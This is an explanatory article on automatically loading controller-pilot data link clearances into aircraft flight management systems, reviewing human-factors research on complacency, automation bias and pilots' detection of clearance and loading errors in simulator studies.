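# Automatic loading of air traffic clearances and the detection of errors

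## How a clearance reaches the aircraft, and which steps can be automated

An air traffic clearance is a controller's authorisation or instruction to an aircraft, such as a route, altitude, speed or heading. Controllers change clearances during a flight because of weather, other traffic or closed airspace, and each change is called a clearance amendment. For most of aviation's history, controllers gave amendments by voice radio and pilots entered them by hand. More recently, data link has allowed controllers to send clearances as text messages, currently through controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC). Automatic loading moves the content of the message into the flight management system (FMS) without retyping, usually after a pilot approves it. Older papers call this autoload or gating.

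The FMS is the onboard computer that stores the route as a list of named points, or waypoints, with the altitude and speed limits along it. It guides the autopilot along this route, so a mistake in the FMS becomes a mistake in the flight path unless someone notices. Every step between the controller's decision and the aircraft's turn can introduce a mistake, and most steps also give someone a chance to catch an earlier one. Automating a step removes that source of mistakes, but also any chance the step gave someone to catch earlier ones.

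One amendment can serve as the example throughout. In *An Investigation of Flight Deck Data Link in the Terminal Area*, Martin, Dulchinos and colleagues (2013) sent airline crews in a Boeing 747-400 simulator clearances such as "At BOLDR proceed direct CEDES, Cross BOLDR at and maintain 10,000 feet". The crew must cross the waypoint BOLDR at 10,000 feet, stay at that altitude, and fly straight from BOLDR towards CEDES.

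### By voice, with manual entry

The controller chooses the new route and altitude based on the traffic and weather, and may choose badly. The controller then speaks the clearance, starting with the aircraft's call sign. A slip of the tongue can change a number, and a crew with a similar call sign can mistake the instruction for its own. But both pilots hear the clearance at the same moment, as do the other crews on the frequency, who may notice a mix-up.

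The pilot flying controls the aircraft, and the pilot monitoring (in older papers, the pilot not flying) handles the radio. The pilot monitoring writes the clearance down and repeats it to the controller (the readback), who listens for mistakes (the hearback). If the crew heard 11,000 instead of 10,000, a controller who is listening closely can catch the mistake at this point. Long clearances make this process harder for both the crew and the controller. *Flightcrew Human Factors in Message Complexity and Clearance Negotiation* (Cardosi and Lennertz, 2022) cites a study of approach control in which clearances with four or more pieces of information accounted for 26% of the readbacks but 51% of the readback errors.

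A pilot now enters the clearance into the aircraft's systems by typing the waypoints into the FMS on a keypad, adding the 10,000-foot limit at BOLDR, and setting the new altitude on the autopilot's control panel. The pilot can enter a wrong letter or digit at this step. The typed route stays provisional until a pilot activates it, so both pilots can look at it on the map display first. The aircraft then flies the route, and the controller can see on radar whether it turns the right way.

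For *Flight Crew Cooperation during live Controller-Pilot Datalink Communication trials*, Goteman and Dekker observed ten airline flights from the cockpit jump seat. They described the voice procedure as three connected loops. In the communication loop, the controller and both pilots share the clearance. In the intent loop, the pilot flying repeats its main points aloud so the other pilot knows what to expect. In the action loop, the pilot flying sets the new value, and the pilot monitoring looks at it and calls "checked". The pilot monitoring takes part in all three loops, so they can compare what the controller said with what the aircraft is about to do. On one descent into Amsterdam, the pilot flying wanted to be certain of the altitude, had the other pilot ask the controller again, and selected the descent only after the controller confirmed it.

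### By data link, with manual entry

With data link, the controller composes the clearance on the workstation and sends it to one aircraft. *Flight Deck Human Factors Issues for National Airspace System (NAS) En Route* (Cardosi and Lennertz, 2017) notes that no other crew can then accept it by mistake. Other crews also cannot overhear it. The controller can still send the wrong message, and on noticing the error has to call the crew by voice, tell them to disregard the message and have them reject it.

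A sound and a visual signal in the cockpit alert the crew to the message. On the 747-400 that Martin and colleagues simulated, a pilot presses a key marked ATC and the text appears on the small screen also used for the FMS, with the time it was sent, a page number and the options to accept or reject. Some aircraft label the accept option WILCO, short for "will comply". A crew that needs more time can answer STANDBY.

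Pilots can reread the text as often as necessary, so they rely less on memory and can compare the FMS against it. However, the two pilots no longer hear the same words at the same time. The data link manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) therefore asks each pilot to read the message silently before the two discuss it. A pilot who first hears it read aloud tends to "read" what the colleague said. Cardosi and Lennertz report a review of seven carriers in which only one required silent reading, two recommended reading aloud, and four specified no procedure.

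Pilots on eight of the ten flights that Goteman and Dekker observed read messages aloud before answering, apparently to bring the pilot flying back into the exchange. This is sensible, but the crew loses the second independent reading. Crews can involve both pilots and keep that reading if they read silently before they talk. *Pilot Handbook U.S. Domestic Controller/Pilot Datalink Communication (CPDLC) Operations* (2026), from the FAA's data link contractor, L3Harris, recommends that both pilots in American crews read the message silently, agree on its content and intent, and only then act.

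When the cockpit is busy, one pilot can still reply to a message before the other knows it has arrived. On one of Goteman and Dekker's flights, a "direct to" clearance arrived while the commander was talking to the cabin crew. The copilot answered WILCO at once without telling the commander, who checked afterwards what had been sent. The study covered only ten flights with one airline, early in the pilots' experience of data link, so it cannot show how common this is.

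The controller loses more, because a readback contains the clearance as the crew understood it, while WILCO contains only the crew's agreement. A crew that misread 10,000 as 11,000 sends the same reply as a crew that read it correctly, so the controller can't catch the error through hearback. The controller can recover part of this check by sending the message CONFIRM ASSIGNED ALTITUDE. The crew then reports the altitude it believes it was assigned, and any mismatch with the altitude on the controller's display leads to a voice call. The aircraft's systems can fill in some of these reports.

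Typing remains in this version of the procedure, and so do typing errors.

### By data link, with automatic loading

The ICAO manual sets out four steps for a route clearance: read, load, review and respond (extract issued by Canada's air navigation service, NAV CANADA, 2026).

1. Both pilots read the message and make sure they understand it the same way.
2. A pilot presses LOAD. The FMS checks that the format of the clearance fits its navigation database and enters the new route as a modification.
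3. The crew reviews the result on the FMS pages and the map. The route should be complete, with its waypoints in the right order and no gaps the crew cannot resolve, and it should be acceptable for weather and fuel.
4. A pilot activates the route and then answers WILCO, or answers UNABLE and calls the controller.

Many airlines have crews activate the route before answering the clearance. NAV CANADA explains that crews have answered WILCO first and then forgotten to activate the route, or discovered too late that they could not comply.

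Pilots must still type any part of a clearance that the FMS will not load. In the simulator used by Martin and colleagues, the LOAD prompt appeared for some route clearances, and many of those loaded only in part. A crew with the BOLDR clearance might press LOAD, see the leg to CEDES appear, and still have to enter the 10,000 feet by hand. In current American practice, pilots enter departure procedures by hand, and on some aircraft also arrival procedures, holds and "direct to" clearances. Pilots can find it hard to predict which part of a message will load. In a 2001 survey of 747-400 pilots on South Pacific routes, cited by Cardosi and Lennertz, 36% of the 90 who had received loadable messages rated this moderately difficult or difficult. The survey is old, but the variation between aircraft types that causes the difficulty remains.

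Some displays also show only the words CLEARED ROUTE CLEARANCE until the crew loads the route, so silent reading before then is of little use. The American ground system therefore adds a line of plain text with the changed part of the route, which the crew can compare with what the FMS has loaded. The system shortens the line if it exceeds 256 characters, and omits it from simple "proceed direct to" messages.

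| Check | Voice, typed entry | Data link, typed entry | Data link, automatic loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller hears the content repeated | Yes | No | No |
| Both pilots hear the clearance at once | Yes | Only if one reads it aloud | Only if one reads it aloud |
| Other crews can overhear a mix-up | Yes | No | No |
| A pilot works through the clearance while typing it | Yes | Yes | Only for parts that do not load |
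| Wording remains for later comparison | In the pilot's notes | Yes | Yes |
| Only the intended aircraft receives it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Crew can review the route before activating it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Controller can watch the resulting flight path | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Clearance errors and implementation errors

A clearance error is an instruction that is itself wrong or unacceptable. In *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, Hahn and Hansman (1992) used four kinds in a simulator: routes into bad weather, a wrong waypoint for the approach, a wrong destination, and nonsensical routes. If the leg from BOLDR to CEDES runs through a thunderstorm, the controller has made a clearance error, even if everyone carries out the instruction correctly.

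In an implementation error, the instruction is right, but the automation enters it or carries it out wrongly, or does more or less than the person expects. L3Harris' *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026) warns crews of a current case, which arises because waypoint names are not always unique. When a controller sends PROCEED DIRECT IOW, meaning the IOW already on the aircraft's route, some flight management systems (FMS) pick the IOW nearest to the aircraft. This has happened on certain Boeing 737s and on business aircraft with one Honeywell system. The text on the screen and the name in the FMS are correct, but the position is wrong. A crew can catch the error on the map if they remember that the right point must already be on the active route.

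The ground system can cause a similar fault by sending a waypoint's name with coordinates that differ from those in the database. Some aircraft load the coordinates from the message anyway, creating a new point with the same name, and then fly to it.

Data link and automatic loading are meant to prevent ordinary copying mistakes, in which a person mishears or mistypes a clearance. These mistakes belong to neither group.

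Implementation errors and clearance errors require different checks. Comparing the message with the FMS can expose an implementation error but not a clearance error, because a bad clearance that loads correctly will still match. To find a clearance error, somebody has to compare the clearance with the weather, the fuel, the destination or the terrain. Readback has the same limit, because a perfect repetition of a bad route is still a correct readback. At most, it gives the controller and the crew another chance to think about the route.

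### Management by consent

Automatic loading in the cockpit uses management by consent, in which the automation proposes an action and carries it out only after a person agrees. Under management by exception, the automation goes ahead unless a person stops it. Hahn and Hansman noted in 1992 that all the data link systems then proposed would require a pilot's authorisation before the aircraft executed a new clearance. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, still describes loading as following the pilots' review and acceptance.

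In the procedure above, the crew consents three times, by pressing LOAD, by activating the route and by answering the controller. These actions are brief, and a pilot can do all three without having studied the route. Designers can make it harder to consent this way. According to Cardosi and Lennertz, some displays show the accept and reject options only after the pilot has paged through the whole message. Others let the pilot answer before seeing the last page.

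### The controller's own entries

The controller also has a computer to update. The ground system records each flight's cleared route and altitude. It uses this record for the radar label, the block of text beside the aircraft on the controller's screen, and for the software that warns of conflicts between aircraft. After a spoken clearance, the controller normally has to enter the new values separately. If the controller forgets, or enters 11,000 for 10,000, the label is wrong and the warning software may check a path the aircraft will not fly. Delay is also a known problem. Goteman and Dekker cite earlier research in which busy controllers put off updating their flight progress strips, the running record of each flight, although the rules required them to do so while giving the instruction.

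Speech recognition can fill in these entries from the controller's spoken words. With data link, the clearance starts out as data in the ground system. An American controller can draw a reroute on the screen with a trackball, and the system turns it into a route that the aircraft can load. Cardosi and Lennertz note that when a pilot requests an altitude by data link, the American system automatically tests it for conflicts.

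### Use in 2026

Every en route centre in the contiguous United States offers CPDLC, according to L3Harris. These centres handle aircraft between airports, mostly at high altitude. Approach control units do not offer CPDLC, and the FAA has no plans to introduce it there, so a clearance close to the airport, like the San Francisco example, would still come by voice. Airport towers are a separate part of the programme. Aviation Week's *Checklist* counts 62 that could send departure clearances by data link by 2018.

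The FAA's *NAC Data Comm* (2024) reports that 41% of airline traffic used en route data link in October 2024, when one of the twenty centres had yet to start. By July 2025, according to NBAA (2025), the American business aviation association, 3,473 airline aircraft and 3,689 general aviation aircraft had used the service within three months. Aircraft must be able to load at least some route messages to take part, so the ability to load messages automatically has spread with data link in American en route airspace. These figures count flights and aircraft, not how often crews press LOAD.

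The rollout is not complete. Messages for holding, weather deviations and turns at a later waypoint are being introduced centre by centre. The NAC Joint Analysis Team, which advises the FAA, gave 2027 as the planned date for full services. In July 2026 L3Harris listed en route uplinks and route requests at the New York and Washington centres as temporarily switched off.

European rules require data link equipment at high altitude. OPSGROUP's *Datalink in Europe* reports that since 4 November 2025 the central flight planning system of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, has rejected plans for flights above about 28,500 feet that do not declare CPDLC correctly. The equipment rules do not require crews to log on, but several control centres do, including Maastricht and Karlsruhe. The network provider SITA's *Summer 2025* gives a figure of around 60% of commercial flights.

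Automatic loading is probably much rarer in Europe than that figure suggests. The European requirement is based on a technical standard called ATN B1, and according to NAV CANADA only a few ATN B1 aircraft can load a route clearance directly. Most aircraft with FANS 1/A, the older standard used over the oceans and in the United States, can do so. Many European crews therefore work in the middle arrangement, in which a pilot reads the clearance as text on a screen and types it in.

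Over the North Atlantic, controllers have no direct voice contact with most aircraft, and spoken messages pass through a radio operator or a satellite link. Data link therefore matters more there, and FANS 1/A lets most of the aircraft that use it load clearances. NAV CANADA, whose Gander centre controls the western side of the ocean, tells crews to load route clearances whenever the aircraft allows it. According to a headline in OPSGROUP's *There is a CPDLC trial running in the US*, Gander is bringing back oceanic reroutes by data link.

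## Why automatic loading might hide errors, and what each explanation predicts

A pilot who types the BOLDR clearance has to handle every waypoint and limit in it, while a pilot who presses LOAD can skip most of this work. Researchers have proposed several reasons why loading might lead pilots to miss more errors, and one reason why it might lead them to miss fewer. They developed most of these ideas for autopilots, alarms and engine monitors, so applying them to clearances takes some inference.

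### Four reasons to expect more missed errors

People who carry out a process themselves tend to know its current state because they need that knowledge for their next action. *In, on, and out of the loop* (Barshi, 2024) calls such a person "in the loop". Someone who supervises automation and must step in if it fails is "on the loop", which Barshi considers the hardest position. Barshi reserves "out of the loop" for people with no control or no feedback. Other researchers also use it for a supervisor who has lost track of what the automation is doing, which is the danger with automatic loading.

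If this explanation is right, a crew that loaded the BOLDR clearance should know less about it than a crew that typed it. An experimenter could blank the screens a minute later and ask both crews where the aircraft turns next and at what altitude. The crew that loaded the clearance should do worse even in a quiet cockpit, because the proposed cause is the lack of typing rather than distraction. If both crews did equally well, that would be strong evidence against the explanation. This result is quite possible, since a pilot can copy C-E-D-E-S letter by letter without thinking about where CEDES is.

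Complacency, by contrast, comes from competition between tasks. A pilot who is flying by hand, talking to the cabin crew or preparing an approach attends to the tasks that will go wrong if neglected. The loaded route seems to need no attention, so the pilot checks it less often than necessary. Missed errors should therefore increase with the amount of other work and almost vanish when the pilot has nothing else to do. Recent experience should matter too, so a crew whose last fifty loads were correct should check less than a crew that had a faulty one yesterday.

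Parasuraman and Riley (1997) count both failures of monitoring and biased decisions among the results of relying too much on automation. Automation bias is a problem of decisions, in which the pilot may look straight at the loaded route but treats the computer's output as the answer instead of searching for further information. The pilot assumes the route is good because the FMS accepted the clearance and the map shows an unbroken line, although the FMS has checked only the format. If the 10,000-foot limit fails to load and the crew misses this because no alert appears, the crew has made an omission error. If the crew activates a route to the wrong IOW although the map shows an odd turn, it has made a commission error.

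This explanation predicts that people will miss errors even when they have time to spare and the contrary evidence is in plain view. They may never look for that evidence, or they may see it and give it less weight than the computer's output. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tried to distinguish these two possibilities using written scenarios. A designer who put the controller's text next to the loaded route would help pilots who don't look, but would do little for pilots who look and discount what they see.

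The last of the four explanations is that people look where and when they expect something to change. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, describe a model of this kind by Rankin, Woltjer and Field. In it, a crew keeps fitting what it sees to its current understanding of the flight, and can overlook signs that do not fit until it suddenly notices the mismatch. A pilot who loads the BOLDR clearance expects a new leg to CEDES and will probably notice if it is missing, but has no reason to look further down the route, where the load may have deleted a speed limit.

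Detection should then depend much more on where an error appears than on whether anyone typed the clearance. A pilot who types a new waypoint can also miss a change that the FMS makes elsewhere on its own. Olson and Sarter tested airline pilots with automation that did more than the pilots had asked for.

### Why loading might help instead

Typing a clearance takes time, keeps one pilot's eyes on a keypad, and is mostly copying, which is a poor way to check whether a route makes sense. A crew that loads the clearance in two seconds can spend the time saved on the weather radar, fuel and terrain. The extra attention should help them catch clearance errors, especially when they are busy. Hahn and Hansman's simulator experiments are directly relevant because they included deliberately bad routes.

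Shinar and colleagues (1998) found a similar effect in driving, where learner drivers noticed and remembered more signs in cars with automatic gearboxes. The benefit may be smaller for experienced pilots, who can type a waypoint with little thought.

The freed-attention and complacency explanations both assume that people have limited attention and that automation frees some of it. They differ on whether the crew uses that attention to judge the route or moves on to another task, such as the next checklist. An experiment that measured only how much time loading saves could not show which explanation is right.

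| Explanation | Clearance errors caught, compared with typing | Implementation errors caught, compared with typing | Test that could refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Fewer | Fewer | Crews that load know the route as well as crews that type |
| Complacency | Fewer when busy | Fewer when busy | Extra work makes no difference |
| Automation bias | Fewer, if a clean load passes for approval | Fewer | Crews reject a bad load once they have time and contrary evidence |
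| Expectation | About the same | Fewer where the load changes something unexpected | Crews catch unexpected changes as often as expected ones |
| Freed attention | More, especially when busy | About the same, or more | Crews spend the saved time on other tasks |

One crew could show several of these effects in a single descent. The effects could also cancel out, so an experiment might find no overall difference between typing and loading even if they were present.

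### Missed failures in the laboratory

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that such automation affects performance. Forty people worked on a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed either high or low throughout. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

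Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught 33% of the failures, while those whose automation had variable reliability caught 82%. The difference appeared after about twenty minutes. In a second experiment, participants whose only task was monitoring caught nearly all the failures, whether reliability was constant or variable.

This second result is more useful for choosing between the explanations. People who only monitored were no more active in controlling the system than people who also had to track and manage fuel, yet they missed almost nothing. Passivity alone therefore did not cause the misses, which fits complacency better than the out-of-the-loop explanation. The result suggests that a crew with little to do at cruise would catch more errors than a busier crew descending towards an airport. A loading function also resembles the constant condition, because it behaves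 the same way from month to month.

The automation in this experiment failed far more often than certified aircraft equipment does, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in theirs. People doing all three tasks still detected the failure less often than people who watched for engine malfunctions without automation. More of them caught it in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten, and detection declined in the same way in a simple watching task. People therefore miss more the longer they watch, even without competing work, so complacency cannot fully explain the missed failures.

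Poor placement of the display does not explain the effect either. Duley and colleagues (1997) put the automated display in the participants' line of sight, on top of the tracking task, and people still missed failures because they were attending to something else. By the same logic, having the map directly in front of them does not guarantee that pilots will take in how loading a clearance has changed it.

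Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that people monitored automation better when the automated task was returned to them from time to time. This was true whether the return was based on a model of the operator or on the person's own performance. The out-of-the-loop explanation predicts this improvement because doing the task refreshes the person's picture of it. The complacency explanation also predicts it, because manual work interrupts the habit of leaving the automation unchecked.

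A computer simulation suggests that these explanations may not need to refer to attitudes. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a network of simple connected units that learns from experience. The network reproduces the basic complacency effect, the influence of variable reliability and task complexity, and the benefit of returning control. It has no trust or laziness, so ordinary learning may be enough to produce these effects.

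Most of these participants were not pilots, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. According to the review, automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. Mosier and colleagues (1998) studied automation bias in professional pilots.

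### What an aid costs and what it gains

Skitka asked whether people miss these events because of the automation or would have missed them anyway. Eighty students tracked a target, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on another six.

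Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, the aided students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six. Almost a quarter of them followed it every time, and only one never did.

Excessive trust, at least as people report it, does not explain this. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it guessed about 81%. They underestimated it and still relied on it. This fits the view of automation bias as a decision-making shortcut better than the idea that people stop checking because they think the machine never fails.

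The aid still improved overall performance in this experiment. Aided students made about 11 more correct responses than unaided students on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. Overall, they made 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for the unaided students. At these rates, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about one event in five. But this calculation gives every event the same weight, and in a cockpit one wrong route towards high ground can matter more than a great many saved keystrokes.

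The results counted against the freed-attention explanation. If the aid had freed much attention, the students who used it should have tracked the target better, but they did not, and they rated the experiment as no easier. However, automatic loading might free more attention than this aid did, because entering a route automatically saves more work than announcing an event.

### Pilots flying by hand and on autopilot

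A more recent experiment with licensed pilots had mixed results. Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, put twenty pilots in a moving simulator at Delft University of Technology. One engine gradually lost power in some flights, and ice built up on the aircraft in others. Each pilot met each problem twice, once while flying by hand and once with the autopilot on. No alarm announced either problem.

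Pilots took about 21 seconds on average to notice the engine failure, whether they flew by hand or with the autopilot on, but they noticed different signs. With the autopilot on, 13 of the 20 first noticed the drop on an engine gauge. When flying by hand, only seven did, and the other 13 felt the aircraft rolling and turning. The researchers take this as support for the freed-attention explanation, since pilots who did not have to steer seem to have scanned the gauges better.

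Icing produced no clear sign on the displays. Pilots detected it after 70 seconds when flying by hand and 78 seconds on autopilot, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Eight pilots on autopilot noticed only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two flying by hand. Those two had apparently been correcting for the ice without realising it. The autopilot moved the control column as it compensated for the ice, and pilots with their hands on the column noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier on average than those whose hands were off it.

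A loading error is more like the engine failure than the icing, because it appears as text and lines on a display and a pilot cannot feel it through the controls. That favours the freed-attention explanation, provided the pilot looks at the right display. But the comparison is limited, because flying by hand occupies a pilot continuously, while typing a clearance takes seconds and makes the pilot work through the words that may be wrong.

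Older studies of control tasks disagree in a similar way. As van den Eijkel and colleagues recount, people who actively controlled a simple tracking task noticed changes in its behaviour sooner than people who only watched. In simulators of large jets, however, passive pilots noticed deviations in heading and pitch sooner, possibly because flying a complex aircraft by hand left the active pilots less attention for anything else.

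### Do the effects grow with the degree of automation?

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) later combined 18 such experiments in a meta-analysis of how much work the automation took over. With more automation, people performed better and had less to do as long as it worked, but when it failed, they performed worse and knew less about the situation. Researchers have nicknamed this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The losses became marked once automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

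Automatic loading only partly fits such a scale. The National Research Council's *Automation* (1997) reprints a ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, on which the computer at step five carries out a suggestion if the human approves. Loading matches that step and is management by consent. But on Sheridan's scale the computer also chooses the action, whereas with loading a controller has chosen the route and the computer only enters it. Pilots who type a clearance are also carrying out someone else's choice. The large losses that Onnasch and colleagues found for automated choices may therefore not fully apply to loading.

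Researchers also disagree about whether the pattern holds for skilled people doing real work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) looked for it among operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied that the study used an unsuitable form of automation, had no measure of routine performance and may have had too little statistical power. They also said that the operators' own ratings did point to the effect. The study was a weak test, as these criticisms show, but that does not establish that the effect occurs in control rooms. Laboratory detection rates are also a poor guide to how many loading errors airline crews would miss, because crews have training, procedures and a second person to check the first.

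### The dispute over complacency

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) object altogether to complacency as an explanation. They call it a folk model, an everyday idea that looks scientific. They argue that it replaces one label with another without breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no observation could prove it wrong, and that people apply it to situations it does not fit. For example, an investigator might blame complacency when a crew activates a bad route, then cite the same error as evidence of complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather study characteristics of performance than infer states of mind.

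Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) responded by defending three related ideas: situation awareness (a person's knowledge of what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings, and that each is distinct from performance. That distinction avoids the circularity. For example, an experimenter can record how often a pilot looks at the loaded route separately from whether the pilot catches the error, and may find that a pilot looked often but still missed it.

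The critics are right to object to loose uses of "complacency" and to studies that infer it from missed failures alone, as the 1993 experiment did. But they go too far in claiming that nothing could disprove the idea. The attention version predicts that misses will nearly disappear when people have only one task, and the 1993 experiment could have contradicted that prediction.

De Boer and Dekker surveyed 200 airline pilots, mostly through the Dutch pilots' association, to compare the complacency model of Parasuraman and Manzey with the expectation-based one. They asked about each pilot's last "automation surprise", a moment when the automation did something unexpected. After the surprise, 59% of pilots trusted the automation as much as before. In 89% of cases, pilots had noticed the problem without help from an alert or a colleague. Pilots named too much trust or complacency as a cause in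 38 of the 180 cases, or 21%. The paper's figure of 12% is the share of all 315 causes that pilots listed.

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the expectation-based model fits better. Their evidence is weaker than this suggests, because a survey about surprises can't include problems that pilots never noticed, such as an undetected bad load, and few people would readily describe themselves as complacent. The most common cause of surprise, at 63%, was a system malfunction, which the researchers reinterpret as pilots not understanding the system. The survey still shows that crews often discover odd behaviour without help, and that a single surprise does not necessarily destroy their trust.

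### When rare checking makes sense

The psychologist Neville Moray raised a different objection, partly in work with Toshiyuki Inagaki. A person with several things to watch should look most often at those that change or fail most often. A person who follows this rule will look only occasionally at something that almost never fails, and so will sometimes miss a failure. To prove complacency, a researcher therefore needs more than a missed failure. The researcher has to work out how often a sensible person would have looked and show that the operator looked less often.

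*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* reports an attempt to do so. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation like the one described above, and finds the one with the lowest penalty. Applied to earlier data, it showed that people with constantly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient over time. Complacency should have made them less efficient as their experience of good automation grew.

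This example applies Moray's point to loading, using some invented numbers. The pilots in de Boer and Dekker's survey flew a median of 28 flights a month, or roughly 300 a year after allowing for leave. If half of these flights bring one clearance that the crew can load, each pilot sees 150 loads a year. The other assumptions are that a careful check takes 20 seconds and that an airline has 2,000 such pilots flying in pairs. The error rates in the table are also invented.

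| Assumed share of loads with an error | One pilot meets an error about every | Errors met in a 30-year career | Checking time per error met | Errors per year across the airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 months | 45 | 33 minutes | 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 years | 4.5 | 5.6 hours | 150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 67 years | 0.45 | 56 hours | 15 |

In the middle row, a pilot spends 5.6 hours on checks for every error. The checks are clearly worthwhile if the error could send the aircraft towards a mountain or another aircraft, but their value is doubtful if the only result would be a small wrong turn that the controller corrects with one call. A sensible crew would therefore check a loaded descent near high ground more carefully than a shortcut over the ocean with no other traffic nearby, and a researcher should not call the lighter check complacent.

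Moray's defence works less well for Skitka's students, because their aid failed on twelve events in 100, they knew it was unreliable, and the gauges that would have exposed its mistakes were on the same screen. Loading also differs from monitoring the gauges in these experiments because it happens at a known moment. The crew has to decide how thoroughly to read one new route, which the procedure already requires them to review, rather than how often to check a process that runs for half an hour.

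Because errors are rare, pilots also get little practice at catching them and little feedback on their checking. A pilot who skips the check will almost always find that nothing went wrong. Barshi asks pilots and controllers to maintain "proper paranoia", the awareness that even very reliable automation may misbehave at any minute. In the bottom row of the table, this means being ready for an error 150 times a year when the chance of meeting one in a career is about 36%. The airline would still load 15 wrong routes a year.

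## Experiments in which the controller's clearance was wrong

One way to test these explanations is to send pilots clearances they ought to refuse and count the refusals. Chandra (1989), in *An Evaluation of Automation for Flight Path Management in Transport Category Aircraft*, did this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with six airline pilots who flew the Boeing 757 or 767. Each pilot flew nine descents towards Denver in a simplified simulator, while a student in another room played the controller. About a third of the amendments were bad. Some sent the aircraft into thunderstorms or to Colorado Springs, while others began an approach at a waypoint not valid for that approach or set an altitude limit at a waypoint no longer on the route.

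The pilots flew three descents in each of three arrangements. In the voice arrangement, they listened to the clearance, read it back and typed it into the FMS. In the text arrangement, they read the clearance on the FMS screen, pressed a key to accept it and typed it in. In the map arrangement, they received the same text, but the system had already loaded the new route and drew it as a dashed line on the map display, so they only had to accept and activate it.

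| Arrangement | Bad clearances | Noticed before accepting | Noticed later | Never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, typed entry | 19 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Text, typed entry | 20 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Text and map, automatic loading | 21 | 7 | 10 | 4 |

Pilots missed 19% of the bad clearances in the most automated arrangement and 5% when clearances came by voice, but they also noticed more of the bad clearances immediately in the most automated one. Chandra concluded that the pilots' awareness was about the same in all three arrangements. Hahn and Hansman, who based their own experiment on this one, interpreted the same counts as a sign that automation and the lack of a readback may have harmed detection.

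Chandra's reading is safer because pilots missed only five errors in the voice and map arrangements combined. If those misses had fallen at random among the 40 bad clearances, there would be about a one in five chance that at most one occurred with voice.

A larger sample would have made the difference between the voice and map arrangements more certain without explaining it, because three things changed together. With the map, pilots saw the route drawn, did not read it back and did not type it. Comparing the map with text helps a little, because neither arrangement had a readback. Pilots missed 15% of the errors with text and 19% with the map, which is almost the same. But these two arrangements still differed in both display and loading, so a helpful map could have hidden some harm from automatic loading.

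The display can matter by itself. Wanke and Hansman's *Hazard Evaluation and Operational Cockpit Display of Ground-Measured Windshear Data* describes trials in the same simulator in which pilots received warnings of wind shear, a sudden change of wind that can bring down a landing aircraft. The warnings came by voice, as text or as a symbol on the map, and pilots had nothing to load. They made the wrong decision in 8% of cases with the map, 17% with voice and 27% with text.

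Chandra also found that, with the map, some pilots always compared the new route with their paper charts before accepting it, some accepted it first and checked afterwards, and others never looked at the charts. Some pilots who saw a problem ahead said nothing for a while, because they expected the controller to change the route again before they reached it. A count of objections can therefore understate what pilots have noticed, and with only six pilots, the habits of a few could shift the totals.

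### Separating the loading from the display

Hahn and Hansman varied the display, the readback and the method of entry separately. Their nine volunteers were 757 and 767 pilots from one airline who averaged 2,583 hours in cockpits with electronic displays. A clearance arrived by voice, as text on its own screen, or as a flashing route on the map with the new altitude and speed marked on the flight instruments. The pilot had to read it back to the controller in some runs but not in others. The pilot then either typed the clearance into the FMS or loaded it with two keystrokes.

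This gives twelve combinations. For lack of time, the researchers tested typing without readback only with voice clearances, which left ten. Each pilot flew ten descents of about twenty minutes, one for each combination, towards airports between Washington and Boston, while a researcher acted as the second pilot. Every descent contained five amendments, of which one led into bad weather and another contained a routing error. The researchers changed the order of displays, procedures and scenarios from pilot to pilot so that practice would not favour any one combination.

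### An approach fix from the wrong approach

In one descent to New York's LaGuardia airport, the aircraft starts over Albany at 18,000 feet. The first amendment to its clearance is harmless. The airport then changes its landing runway from 22 to 31, and the controller's second amendment sends the aircraft via Pawling and Bridgeport, through a line of thunderstorms. A pilot who accepts it flies into the storm and receives a better route only at Pawling. The third amendment, which leads to the Deer Park waypoint, is acceptable.

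The routing error occurs ten miles before Deer Park. The controller tells the pilot to fly direct to DIALS and descend to 2,500 feet, and clears the aircraft for the localizer approach to runway 31. A localizer is a radio beam that an aircraft follows along the line of the runway. DIALS is a waypoint on a different approach to runway 31, the Expressway Visual. It lies southwest of the airport, well away from the localizer, so an aircraft that flew there would have a gap in its route between DIALS and the localizer approach.

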